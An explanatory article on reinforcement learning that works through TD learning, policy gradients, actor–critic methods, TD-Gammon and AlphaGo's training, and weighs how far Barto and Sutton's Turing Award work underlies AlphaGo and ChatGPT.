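# Reinforcement learning in AlphaGo and ChatGPT: what they share and where the comparison breaks down

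## What is reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from a reward signal, a number that measures how well it did. The reward does not show what the system should have done instead. For example, a program that learns a board game this way has to work out which moves are good from the results of the games it plays.

The computer scientists Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton gave reinforcement learning its modern form from the late 1970s on. In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, named them winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Its announcement (ACM, 2025) singled out AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, and the chatbot ChatGPT as achievements of the field. A computer can work out the reward in Go because the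 rules determine who has won, but somebody has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is good.

### Noughts and crosses

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, starts from noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), which can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The learner, or *agent*, plays crosses. The *environment* is everything the agent cannot change at will, which here means the board, the rules and the opponent. The *state* is the arrangement of marks on the board, and an *action* is placing a cross in a free square. After each action the opponent replies, the agent faces a new state, and the environment gives it a *reward*, say 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, including draws. One complete game is an *episode*.

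The agent chooses its moves by a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given state. A beginner's policy might give each of the nine squares on the empty board a probability of 1/9. Learning means changing the policy so that it collects more reward, and what counts is the total. The *return* is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode. If Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, then the return from step t is

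Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, a win is worth 1 however long it takes. With γ = 0.9, a win on the agent's third move from now is worth 0.9² = 0.81, so quick wins are worth more than slow ones. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Tasks that never end, such as running a refinery, usually need a γ below 1, because otherwise the sum of rewards could grow without limit.

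A *value function* estimates the expected return from a state under a given policy. It is written v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s], where E is the average over everything that might happen next. In this game, with γ = 1, the value of an unfinished position is the probability of winning from it. Reward and value can differ widely in the middle of a game. Suppose crosses threaten two lines at once and the opponent threatens none. The opponent can block only one line, so the value is close to 1 even though no reward has arrived yet.

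Sutton and Barto's player keeps a table with a value for every arrangement of the board. Positions with three crosses in a row get 1, lost positions and full boards get 0, and all others start at 0.5 as a guess. On its turn, the player looks up the position each possible move would produce and usually picks the one with the highest value. As it plays, it corrects the table by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which improves a prediction by moving it towards a later prediction. Although the table contains no plans, the player learns to set traps several moves deep against a short-sighted opponent.

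A task of this kind is called a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities, written p(s′, r | s, a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ with reward r. In noughts and crosses, they depend on how the opponent tends to play. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. The marks on the board meet this condition, at least against an opponent who looks only at the board, because the order in which they were made does not matter.

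Standard MDP theory assumes that the agent knows all these probabilities and can therefore calculate the best policy directly. RL drops this assumption, as ACM points out, and lets the agent learn by playing. Minimax, a method from game theory, doesn't need these probabilities either, but it assumes a perfect opponent. A minimax player would avoid any position from which it could lose, even if in practice it always wins from there because this particular opponent blunders.

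The agent cannot change how its reward is calculated. Sutton and Barto treat that calculation as part of the environment because it defines the task, and they warn against rewarding anything except the actual goal. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when that loses the game.

### Reward in place of right answers

Much of machine learning instead uses *supervised learning*, in which the system gets examples with the right answer attached and training shifts its output towards that answer. In UMass Amherst's *Positive Reinforcement* (2025), Philip Thomas, who co-directs an RL laboratory at the university, gives the classic example of recognising handwritten letters, where people know which ones are an A. RL is for problems where, in his words, "we just know how good the outcome is". His own laboratory works on insulin doses for type 1 diabetes. A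 program can try a dose and measure how close the patient's blood glucose came to the target, even though nobody has specified the correct dose.

Sutton and Barto describe this as the difference between instruction and evaluation. Instruction gives the learner the correct action regardless of what it did, while evaluation scores the action it took without showing whether another would have earned more.

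Rewards carry little information. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) argued that a teacher who can only reward and punish can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing the text and being hit for every wrong guess would end up very sore. In noughts and crosses, a teacher who knew the right answers could correct up to five moves a game and name the better square each time, whereas the reward is a single number at the end. Turing concluded that a learning machine would also need other channels, such as a language for receiving orders.

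The learner has only that one number to work out which of its moves deserve the credit. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called this the credit-assignment problem in 1961. That same year, the British researcher Donald Michie built a machine that dealt with the problem in a crude way. He had no computer available, so he used 304 matchboxes and coloured beads to make a player of noughts and crosses. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) calls it a "trial-and-error device". Each box stood for a position and each colour for a move, and a bead drawn at random decided what to play. Michie added three beads for every move the machine had made in a game it won, and removed the beads it had played in a game it lost.

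When every move in a won game gets the same reward, a blunder is rewarded as much as the move that won the game. Blunders are more common in lost games than in won ones, so these errors average out, but only over many games. A value function makes it possible to assign credit more precisely, because its estimate can fall midway through a game when the position gets worse.

An agent that learns from its own actions also has to try different ones. Suppose the player opens its first game in the corner and wins. The value of that opening rises above 0.5, the value of all the others. A player that always chooses the opening with the highest value will keep opening in the corner as long as that value stays highest, and may never find out that the centre is better. This is the conflict between *exploration* and *exploitation*. Pure supervised learning does not have this conflict, because the learner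 is given the right answer whatever it does.

Sutton and Barto tested how much a learner loses by never exploring. They generated 2,000 *bandit* problems, named after the slot machine, each with 1,000 pulls and ten levers that had different average payouts. The best possible average was about 1.55 per pull. A greedy method, which always pulled the lever with the best record so far, levelled off at about 1 and found the best lever in only about a third of the problems. A method that pulled a random lever one time in ten usually found the best lever sooner, but could never pull it more than 91% of the time (the 90% of pulls that were greedy, plus a tenth of the random ones). A method that pulled a random lever one time in a hundred learned more slowly but would do better in the long run. Mathematicians have studied this trade-off between exploring and using what is already known for decades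 without resolving it.

### Neural networks and language models

A table is enough for noughts and crosses, where nine squares with three possible contents allow at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, so a program can visit only a tiny fraction of them. It has to apply what it learned in one position to similar ones, usually with a neural network.

A *neural network* is a formula with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as an encoded board position, passes them through layers of multiplication and addition with a simple non-linear function in between, and outputs another list, such as a value for the position or a probability for each move. Training consists of *gradient steps*. In each step, the program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would improve the result, then moves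 every weight slightly in its direction. It repeats this with the next batch of data, often millions of times.

A *token* is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word. A *language model* is a neural network that takes in the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, the program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. The text contains the right answer at every step, so pretraining has the form of learning from correct answers and uses no reward. RL can then train the model further because the model has the form of a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action.

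### From Turing to the Turing Award

Turing proposed building a machine with something like a child's mind and then educating it. Events shortly before a punishment signal should become less likely to happen again, and events before a reward more likely. He tried this on one small machine and taught it "a few things", but he admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

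Arthur Samuel got much further with checkers (draughts). His program looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features such as the balance of pieces, and improved its scoring with experience, partly by playing against itself. His 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play a better game than the person who wrote the program. Samuel specified by hand that having more pieces than the opponent is good, rather than leaving the program to learn it. With the sign reversed, he noted, the program would try to give its pieces away, and learning would make it better at doing so.

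Interest then faded, partly, according to Sutton and Barto, because many researchers in the 1960s talked of rewards and punishments but built systems that learned from correct answers. Harry Klopf, a scientist working for the US Air Force, thought researchers had lost sight of a learner's drive to get a result out of the world. He helped find money for a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to examine his ideas, and Barto joined the university as a postdoctoral researcher in 1977. Klopf had been corresponding about animal learning with Sutton, then a Stanford undergraduate, and recommended him to the group. Sutton began working with Barto in 1978 and completed his doctorate under him.

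By late 1979 Barto and Sutton had noticed that hardly anyone had studied the simple idea of a learning system "that wants something" as a computing problem. Barto recalled in Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* that the work was "extremely unfashionable" and that at times he could not get funding. Through the 1980s and after, the two developed many of the field's basic methods, together and with others, including TD learning, policy gradients and the actor–critic design. Their textbook appeared in 1998 and has been cited more than 75,000 times. The large practical successes came in the past fifteen years or so, when researchers combined RL with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. When he and Barto won the Turing Award, Sutton described it on social media as an award for "reviving this essential but still nascent idea".

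### What the award announcement claims

On 5 March 2025, ACM announced that Barto and Sutton had won the 2024 Turing Award for "developing the conceptual and algorithmic foundations of reinforcement learning". In the announcement, ACM calls AlphaGo's victory over "the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017" the "most prominent example of RL" and the development of ChatGPT "another major achievement". ACM describes ChatGPT as a large language model "trained in two phases" and links RL only to the second, which uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) "to capture human expectations". RLHF trains a model by RL, using a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs.

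ACM makes a more guarded claim about ChatGPT than about AlphaGo. It presents AlphaGo's win as an example of RL, but says only that RL played a part in ChatGPT. It does not say how large that part was, or whether the algorithms used were Barto and Sutton's own.

Others were less careful. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) had funded Barto's research for years, and its *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* lists chatbots first among the things that RL methods "built on Sutton and Barto's work" now underpin. UMass Amherst went further and credited ChatGPT's near-human phrasing to trial and error, with rewards for sounding more human. That can't be right as it stands, because a model trained only to predict the next token of human writing already sounds a good deal like a human without ever having received a reward.

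## Which learning methods come from Barto and Sutton, and how do they work?

ACM did not specify in its announcement whether Barto and Sutton developed the algorithms behind AlphaGo and ChatGPT. The three most relevant methods are temporal-difference (TD) learning, policy gradients and the actor–critic design. Sutton turned TD learning into a general method, and he and Barto built an influential actor–critic system with Charles Anderson, another of Barto's students. Ronald Williams, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, developed the basic policy-gradient rule, although one of Sutton's ideas makes it work much better.

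### Temporal-difference learning

Suppose a forecaster estimates every day how likely it is to rain on the coming Saturday, and the estimate is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, used this example to compare two ways of learning. The conventional method is to wait until Saturday and compare Monday's forecast with the actual weather, while temporal-difference (TD) learning compares it with Tuesday's forecast. Both methods then move Monday's forecast part of the way towards the target, which is either the actual weather or Tuesday's forecast, so that the forecast is better on the next similar Monday. The *step size* α sets how far it moves.

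With α = 0.1, TD learning updates Monday's forecast on Tuesday, to 50 + 0.1 × (75 − 50) = 52.5%. Learning from the outcome updates it only on Saturday, to 50 + 0.1 × (100 − 50) = 55% if it rains or 50 + 0.1 × (0 − 50) = 45% if it stays dry.

If Tuesday's 75% is correct, the two possible Saturday results average 0.75 × 55 + 0.25 × 45 = 52.5%, the same value TD learning reached. TD learning reaches it without depending on how one Saturday happens to turn out. But if Tuesday's forecast was too high, part of that error carries over into Monday's.

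In reinforcement learning, the quantity to predict is usually the return, which can arrive a bit at a time. The target is then the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. If V(s) is the current estimate for state s, r the reward and s′ the next state, the rule is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The difference δ is the *TD error*. It is positive when things went better than the estimate for s implied and negative when they went worse. In noughts and crosses the reward is 0 until the game ends, so the rule moves each position's value towards the value of the next one. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, a position worth 0.5 that leads to one worth 0.8 goes up to 0.53.

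Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, explains why correcting one estimate with another works. The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on, so correct values must have an average TD error of zero in every state. Any values that meet this condition everywhere are also correct. Barto compares the process to "the blind being led by the slightly less blind", because each target contains one real reward, which makes it a little more accurate than the estimate it replaces.

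A later estimate can even be a better target than the real outcome. Sutton imagines a board position that a player knows is bad because it has led to a loss 90% of the time. In one game, the player reaches a new position, moves from there into the bad one, and then wins by luck. Learning from the outcome would rate the new position as winning, because the player won the only game that included it. TD learning moves the new position's estimated chance of winning towards 10%, which is more sensible.

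Sutton also shows how TD learning can go wrong. If the bad position always led to a win when the player reached it from the new one, TD learning would give the new position too low a value. The description of the bad position isn't Markov in this case, because it leaves out how the player got there.

### TD(λ) and the evidence for it

In one-step TD learning, information about an outcome reaches earlier states slowly. For example, a piece starts on D in a row of seven squares, A to G, and moves left or right at random until it reaches A or G. For each square from B to F, the learner estimates the chance that the piece will finish on G. If all the estimates start at 0.5 and the first walk goes D, E, F, G, only the estimate for F changes, because D and E were each followed by a square whose estimate was still 0.5.

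Sutton's TD(λ) lets each TD error correct earlier predictions too, by an amount that shrinks by a factor λ for every step back. If Pₜ is the prediction at step t and w stands for the adjustable weights, the change is

Δwₜ = α(Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ)(∇Pₜ + λ∇Pₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Pₜ₋₂ + …)

where ∇Pₜ is the direction in which a change to the weights would raise prediction Pₜ most. Suppose Wednesday's forecast is 85%, ten points above Tuesday's. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, Tuesday's forecast goes up by 1 point and Monday's by another 0.5. With λ = 0, only Tuesday's changes.

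With λ = 1, every earlier forecast moves by the same amount. If it then rains on Saturday, the daily changes from Monday on (50 to 75, 75 to 85 and so on up to 100) add up to 50 points, which is the gap between Monday's forecast and the outcome. So TD(1) makes the same total correction as learning from the outcome. Sutton proved this for predictions that are a weighted sum of inputs, with the weights updated once per sequence. TD(1) still uses less memory, because the program can keep a running total of the terms in the second bracket instead of storing the whole sequence until the end.

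Sutton tested values of λ from 0 to 1 on the row of squares, where the correct answers for B to F are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. He generated 100 training sets of ten walks each. When he presented each set repeatedly until the predictions settled, λ = 0 gave the smallest errors and λ = 1, which means learning from the outcome, gave the largest. When he presented each set only once, λ = 1 was again the worst, but a λ of about 0.3 did best because λ = 0 was slow to carry information back along a walk.

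This result surprised people because learning from the outcome gives the smallest possible error on the training walks. But ten walks contain a lot of luck, so the closest fit to them is not the best way to predict new ones. Sutton proved that TD(0), trained repeatedly on the same data, settles on the predictions that would be right if the step frequencies in the data were the true probabilities. He also proved that with fresh data its predictions approach the correct values on average. These were the first such proofs for any TD method. They cover only simple weighted sums and small enough learning steps, so they don't guarantee anything about the neural networks that later programs used.

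Sutton says that TD methods cannot be distinguished from supervised learning in single-step problems and improve on it only in multi-step ones. In a single-step problem, such as predicting on Monday whether it will rain on Tuesday, no new evidence arrives between the prediction and the outcome, so there is no later forecast to learn from. In the formula, V(s′) is 0 because the episode is over, so δ becomes r − V(s), the ordinary error between a prediction and the result. Sutton thought multi-step problems were much more common in the real world, but the single-step case matters for chatbots because their training often gives one score to a complete answer.

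### Policy gradients

A program with a value function still needs a rule for choosing actions. The noughts-and-crosses player chose the move with the highest value. This rule can make learning unstable, because a tiny change in two nearly equal values can switch the choice. It also does not suit problems where the best policy is random, as in rock, paper, scissors. A *policy gradient* method instead changes the policy directly, making actions more probable in proportion to how well they turned out.

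Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the basic rule, which he called REINFORCE. He had published versions of it in reports from 1986 on. If θ stands for the weights of the policy and π(a|s) for the probability it gives to action a in state s, then after taking the action and getting reward r, the agent makes the change

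Δθ = α(r − b) ∇ln π(a|s)

The last factor is the direction in which changing the weights makes the chosen action more probable. The logarithm corrects for the agent trying some actions more often than others. Without it, those actions would be strengthened more just because they were tried more often. The number b is the *baseline*, a reward to compare r with.

Take a policy with two actions, A and B, and a score for each, x and y. A *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

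π(A) = eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ)

Actions A and B have scores x and y, which both start at 0, so the softmax gives each action a probability of 50%. The agent samples A and gets a reward of +1. The derivative of ln π(A) is 1 − π(A) = 0.5 with respect to x and −π(B) = −0.5 with respect to y. With a step size of 0.1 and no baseline, x rises to 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and y falls to −0.05. The probability of A is now e⁰·⁰⁵ / (e⁰·⁰⁵ + e⁻⁰·⁰⁵), or about 52.5%.

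With a baseline of 0.5, the reward counts as 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The scores move half as far, to 0.025 and −0.025, and the probability of A rises to about 51.25%.

If B's reward is 0, the agent learns as fast on average with the baseline as without it. Without the baseline, sampling A raises A's probability to 52.5% and sampling B leaves it at 50%, which averages 51.25%. With the baseline, B's reward counts as −0.5, so sampling B makes B less probable and raises A to 51.25%, the same as sampling A does. The baseline therefore removes the effect of chance in which action is sampled. In real problems, baselines remove only part of the effect of chance.

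A baseline matters even more when every reward is positive. If action A gives a reward of 2 and action B gives 1, then without a baseline each action becomes more probable whenever the agent tries it. Choosing B repeatedly early on could make it so probable that the agent almost never tries A again. With any baseline between 1 and 2, every update makes A more probable. Williams credits the idea to Sutton, who called it reinforcement comparison in his 1984 thesis and used a running average of past rewards as the baseline. In Sutton's simulations, the version of REINFORCE with this baseline beat all the other algorithms he tried.

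Williams proved that the average REINFORCE update points in the direction that increases the expected reward fastest, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action. The update requires the probability the agent gave its action and the reward that followed, but no information about how the environment works or how the reward was produced. The reward could come from the rules of Go or from a person who liked an answer, which is a large part of why the same kind of update can train both AlphaGo and ChatGPT.

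The weakness is speed. When a reward arrives only at the end of an episode, REINFORCE applies the same factor, r − b, to every action in it:

Δθ = α(r − b) [∇ln π(a₁|s₁) + ∇ln π(a₂|s₂) + …]

Michie's matchbox machine had the same problem. Williams was not surprised to find this version of REINFORCE "especially slow", because it spreads credit and blame evenly over everything the agent did. He also had no general proof that REINFORCE settles on a good policy. The simplest versions always have some chance of getting stuck on the worse action.

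### The policy gradient theorem

In a task with many steps, changing the policy changes both what the agent does in each state and which states it reaches. For example, a chess player who changes openings will reach different middle games. An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't calculate how a policy change affects which states it reaches, which seems like a serious obstacle to finding the gradient.

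The *policy gradient theorem* shows that the agent doesn't need to. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2000), proved it in this form:

∇J = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) q(s, a)

J is the performance of the policy, such as its expected return from the start. The weight d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, with later visits discounted, and q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in s and following the policy from then on. The formula includes the gradient of the action probabilities, ∇π, but not the gradient of d(s).

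The proof starts from the value of a single state, which is the average of q(s, a) over the policy's actions. Changing the policy affects this average directly, through the action probabilities in that state, and indirectly, through the values of the states that come next. The change in each of those values can be split in the same way. Repeating the split leaves only direct effects, each weighted by how often the policy reaches the state where it occurs. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient by following its policy, since it will visit the states in about those proportions.

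To compute the gradient, a policy-gradient method needs q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s, which is unknown. REINFORCE uses the actual return from that point on, while other methods learn an estimate of q. Sutton and colleagues proved that the gradient stays exact if this estimate has a form that fits the policy and has been trained until its errors no longer affect the gradient.

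The theorem also explains why subtracting a baseline, the same number for every action in a state, from q(s, a) leaves the gradient unchanged. The probabilities of the actions add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0 and the baseline cancels out. The natural baseline is the value of the state, v(s). Subtracting it gives the *advantage*, q(s, a) − v(s), which measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average. In the two-action example, where A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, the state's value is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5.

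At the time, Sutton and colleagues wrote that REINFORCE learned much more slowly than methods with value functions and had "received relatively little attention". But AlphaGo's designers later used the REINFORCE rule in one stage of its training, and PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for its early chatbots, is also a policy-gradient method.

### Policy iteration and the actor–critic design

The actor–critic design combines policy gradients with TD learning. It is easiest to understand through an older method, *policy iteration*, which Ronald Howard devised in 1960. According to *History of Reinforcement learning (IRL part-2)* (2020), Howard's method built on the work of Richard Bellman, who had introduced Markov decision processes and the family of methods called *dynamic programming* a few years earlier. Policy iteration alternates between calculating the value of every state under the current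 policy and changing the policy so that in every state it picks the action with the highest expected r + γv(s′). It stops when the policy no longer changes.

Suppose an agent is in a room where it can take one coin and leave, or walk to a second room. In the second room it can take three coins and leave, or leave with nothing. The discount rate γ is 0.9, and the starting policy takes the coin in the first room and leaves the second room with nothing.

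1. Under this policy the first room is worth 1 and the second is worth 0. The agent can do better in the second room by taking the three coins, so the policy changes there. Walking on from the first room still looks worthless, at 0.9 × 0 = 0.
2. The second room is now worth 3. Walking on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which beats the single coin, so the policy changes in the first room too.
3. The rooms are now worth 2.7 and 3. No change improves on this, and the policy is optimal.

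Howard's method needs to know all the transition probabilities, and it goes through every state in every round. An actor–critic program does both jobs roughly and at the same time, while it acts. One component, the *actor*, holds the policy and chooses the actions. The other, the *critic*, learns the values. After each action the program calculates the TD error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), and uses it twice:

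V(s) ← V(s) + αδ (critic)

θ ← θ + βδ∇ln π(a|s) (actor)

Here β is the actor's own step size. The actor's rule is REINFORCE with δ in place of r − b. This makes sense because, if the critic's values are correct, the average TD error after an action is exactly that action's advantage. *Natural-Gradient Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) describes actor–critic methods as "online approximations to policy iteration". The critic evaluates the policy, as in Howard's first step, and the actor improves it, as in his second, but neither step has to finish before the other begins.

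Suppose the critic starts with a value of 0 for both rooms and α = 0.1. The agent happens to walk on and then take the three coins. Walking on gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the agent learns nothing from it yet. Taking the coins gives δ = 3, which makes that action more probable and raises the second room's value to 0.3. The next time the agent walks on, δ = 0.9 × 0.3 − 0 = 0.27, so walking on becomes more probable even though it brings no coin itself. At first, this is less than the δ of 1 for taking the single coin. Walking on gives the larger δ only once the second room's value has passed about 1.1, so the agent has to keep exploring until then.

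In *Neuronlike Adaptive Elements That Can Solve Difficult Learning Control Problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) used this design to balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart from side to side. The only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track. A push could cause a failure many steps later. The critic learned to predict failure from the state of the pole and cart, so the actor was penalized immediately for any push that increased the predicted risk. The task came from Michie, who had worked on it with Roger Chambers in the 1960s.

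REINFORCE with a learned baseline also has a policy and a value function, but Sutton and Barto's textbook does not classify it as actor–critic. *Being Actor-Critic*, a set of lecture slides, quotes their reason: the program uses the values only as a baseline, not to update the values of earlier states. A poor baseline makes learning noisier, but the average update still points in the right direction because the formula includes the real return. An actor–critic program replaces most of that return with the critic's estimate, so errors in the estimate can train the actor to do the wrong thing.

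The TD error also turned out to resemble a signal in the brain. In experiments starting in the late 1980s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found that dopamine neurons fired in bursts when an animal got an unexpected reward. As the animal learned to expect the reward from an earlier cue, the bursts moved to the cue. In the two rooms, the TD error likewise moves from the coins to the decision to walk on. In 2019, Barto wrote that neuroscientists almost universally accept that these bursts carry errors in predicted reward, and that there is evidence that they are TD errors in particular.

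### TD-Gammon

TD learning had its first striking success in 1992, when Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, used it to train a neural network to play backgammon. His program, TD-Gammon, learned through *self-play*, which means that it generated its training data by playing against itself. The network estimated the chances of winning from a given position. After each roll of the dice, the program chose the move that led to the position with the best estimate. TD learning then moved the estimate for the previous position towards the estimate for the new one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result.

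TD-Gammon started with little knowledge of backgammon and came to play nearly as well as the world's strongest grandmasters. Samuel's earlier checkers program never reached expert level.

The result changed Barto's view of how slow reinforcement learning is. Reinforcement learning needs far more data than supervised learning, and TD-Gammon played more than a million games. But dynamic programming, the standard way to find an optimal strategy, has to go through all of backgammon's roughly 10²⁰ states many times. Barto calculated that a single pass would have taken the fastest computers of the day over 1,000 years. Even at a hundred positions a game, a million games contain only about 10⁸ positions, or one in every trillion. TD-Gammon could learn from so few partly because self-play mostly produces positions that come up in real games.

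TD-Gammon inspired Robert Crites, a student of Barto's, to try reinforcement learning on four lifts in a ten-storey building, a problem with more than 10²² states. After 60,000 hours of simulated operation, his controllers did better in simulation than the best conventional ones that he and Barto knew of. Barto tried to write down the transition probabilities for this system and found it extremely difficult, because they depended on so many passengers, buttons and lifts. Crites didn't need these probabilities, because he could train the controllers using a program that simulated the lifts.

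TD-Gammon had no separate policy to train and chose its moves from its learned values alone, so Barto was using the term loosely when he called it an actor–critic program in his 1995 article. AlphaGo later learned a policy as well as values. Like TD-Gammon, it used neural networks and self-play, but its designers trained the value network on the final results of games rather than by TD learning.

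### Who invented what

In his 1988 paper, Sutton called Samuel's checkers program the "earliest and best-known use" of TD learning, and also listed systems by John Holland and Ian Witten. Sutton separated the idea from these larger programs, showed that it could be used to predict anything that unfolds over time, introduced TD(λ) and proved the first theorems about it. Witten had also described an early form of the actor–critic design in 1977.

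The policy gradient theorem also has several authors. In 1998, Peter Marbach and John Tsitsiklis, building on others' work, published the formula for tasks that never end, where performance means average reward per step. Sutton and his co-authors extended it to tasks with a fixed starting point and found a simpler proof. Vijay Konda and Tsitsiklis independently reached a very similar result about learned estimates of q. Barto was not an author of any of these papers.

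Barto and Sutton also brought together fields that had developed separately. Samuel and Bellman both did their main work in the 1950s, and both used estimates for later states to improve estimates for earlier ones. Yet Barto could not find any place where either had cited the other. He and Sutton recognised that TD learning uses experience to make the kind of estimates that dynamic programming calculates, and their textbook taught both as one subject. They call its chapter on TD learning the most important.

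The NSF's claim that chatbots rely on methods "built on Sutton and Barto's work" is fair for the baseline, the critic and the general framework, but the rule that updates the policy goes back to Williams.

| Method | Who originated it | Barto and Sutton's part |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming and policy iteration | Bellman (1950s), Howard (1960) | Connected it to learning from experience and taught it |
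| TD learning | Samuel (1959), in an early form; Sutton, as a general method | Sutton invented the general method and TD(λ) |
| Actor–critic | Witten (1977), in an early form; Barto and colleagues | Invented the pole-balancing version with Anderson |
| Baseline for rewards | Sutton, in his 1984 thesis | Sutton invented it |
| REINFORCE | Williams, from 1986 on | Taught it |
| Policy gradient theorem | Marbach and Tsitsiklis (1998); Sutton and colleagues | Sutton helped to extend and prove it |
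| TD-Gammon | Tesauro (1992) | Tesauro used Sutton's TD learning |

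## How did AlphaGo combine human games, reinforcement learning and search?

DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the method. A neural network first learned to imitate strong human players. A copy of that network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and another network learned from the copy's games to judge who was winning. During a match, a search program used the trained networks to look ahead. Most of these pieces were standard, and *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) notes that students in a reinforcement learning class at Cornell University already know most of them.

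In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever holds the larger area at the end wins. In AlphaGo's matches, White got 7.5 extra points for moving second, and the half point ruled out draws. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible games. The same calculation for chess gives about 10¹²⁴.

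Go was hard for computers mainly because its positions are difficult to evaluate, according to Barto, Thomas and Sutton in *Some Recent Applications of Reinforcement Learning*. Size alone doesn't explain the difficulty, since chess is also too large to search completely, and even Go on a 9 × 9 board proved exceedingly difficult. A chess program can look some moves ahead, stop, and get a rough score for the position by counting pieces. Go stones are all alike, and a group that looks safe can be lost because of stones far away on the board. In 2002 the computer scientist Martin Müller predicted that nobody would ever find a simple yet reasonable evaluation function for Go. He may have been right, since the one AlphaGo learned is very complex.

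### Imitating human players

DeepMind first used supervised learning to train a policy network on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games that strong players had played on KGS, an online Go server. The 13-layer network was convolutional, so it applied the same small pattern detectors at every point of the board, as image-recognition networks do. Its input described each point with 48 numbers, which encoded features such as whose stone was there and how many empty points its group touched. Its softmax output gave a probability for each legal move.

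Each gradient step made the human's move more probable. With σ for the weights of this *imitating policy*, the change was

Δσ = α∇ln p(a|s)

This is the REINFORCE rule with the reward fixed at 1 and the move a chosen by a human. The program doesn't choose any moves itself at this stage, and the update is the same whether the human won or lost.

DeepMind kept a million positions back for testing. The network's first choice matched the human's move in 57.0% of them, while the best earlier result from another group was 44.4%. But this network was too slow to be useful in a match, because it averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board and took 55 milliseconds per position. AlphaGo used a faster network that took 4.8 milliseconds and scored 55.4%. Without search, the slow network won 69% of its games against the fast one. But inside AlphaGo's search it won only 5%,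 because AlphaGo had time to examine far fewer positions with it.

DeepMind also trained a much cruder *rollout policy* on human moves. It used only small patterns of stones and predicted 24.2% of expert moves, but it could choose a move in two millionths of a second, so the search could use it to play out whole games.

### Learning to win

The *RL policy* started as a copy of the imitating policy. In every training game, the current version played an earlier version drawn at random from a pool. The program added a new version to the pool every 500 rounds. If the policy had played only its latest version, it could have learned tricks that work only against that opponent.

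The reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. After each game, REINFORCE adjusted the probability of every move the policy had made. DeepMind ran the training process twice. The first time, the baseline was 0, so a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1 for every move. The second time, the baseline was the value network's estimate for the position. If that estimate was 0.8, meaning a 90% chance of winning, a win counted as 0.2 (1 − 0.8) and a loss as −1.8 (−1 − 0.8). Silver and colleagues report that this gave "a small performance boost". The method was still REINFORCE with a learned baseline, not an actor–critic design.

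Reinforcement learning took 10,000 rounds of 128 games, or 1.28 million games. It finished in a day on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), whereas training the imitating policy had taken three weeks on the same number. So little training was probably enough partly because the policy already played sensible moves when it started. A policy that started with random moves would have faced the same credit-assignment problem with much less to build on.

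The RL policy won more than 80% of its games against the imitating policy. On the Elo scale, which measures relative playing strength, a 230-point gap corresponds to winning 79% of games, and Silver and colleagues equate that gap with roughly one amateur rank. A day of reinforcement learning therefore improved the policy by a little more than one rank.

The RL policy also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program. Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations before each move, while the RL policy drew each move from its probabilities without any search.

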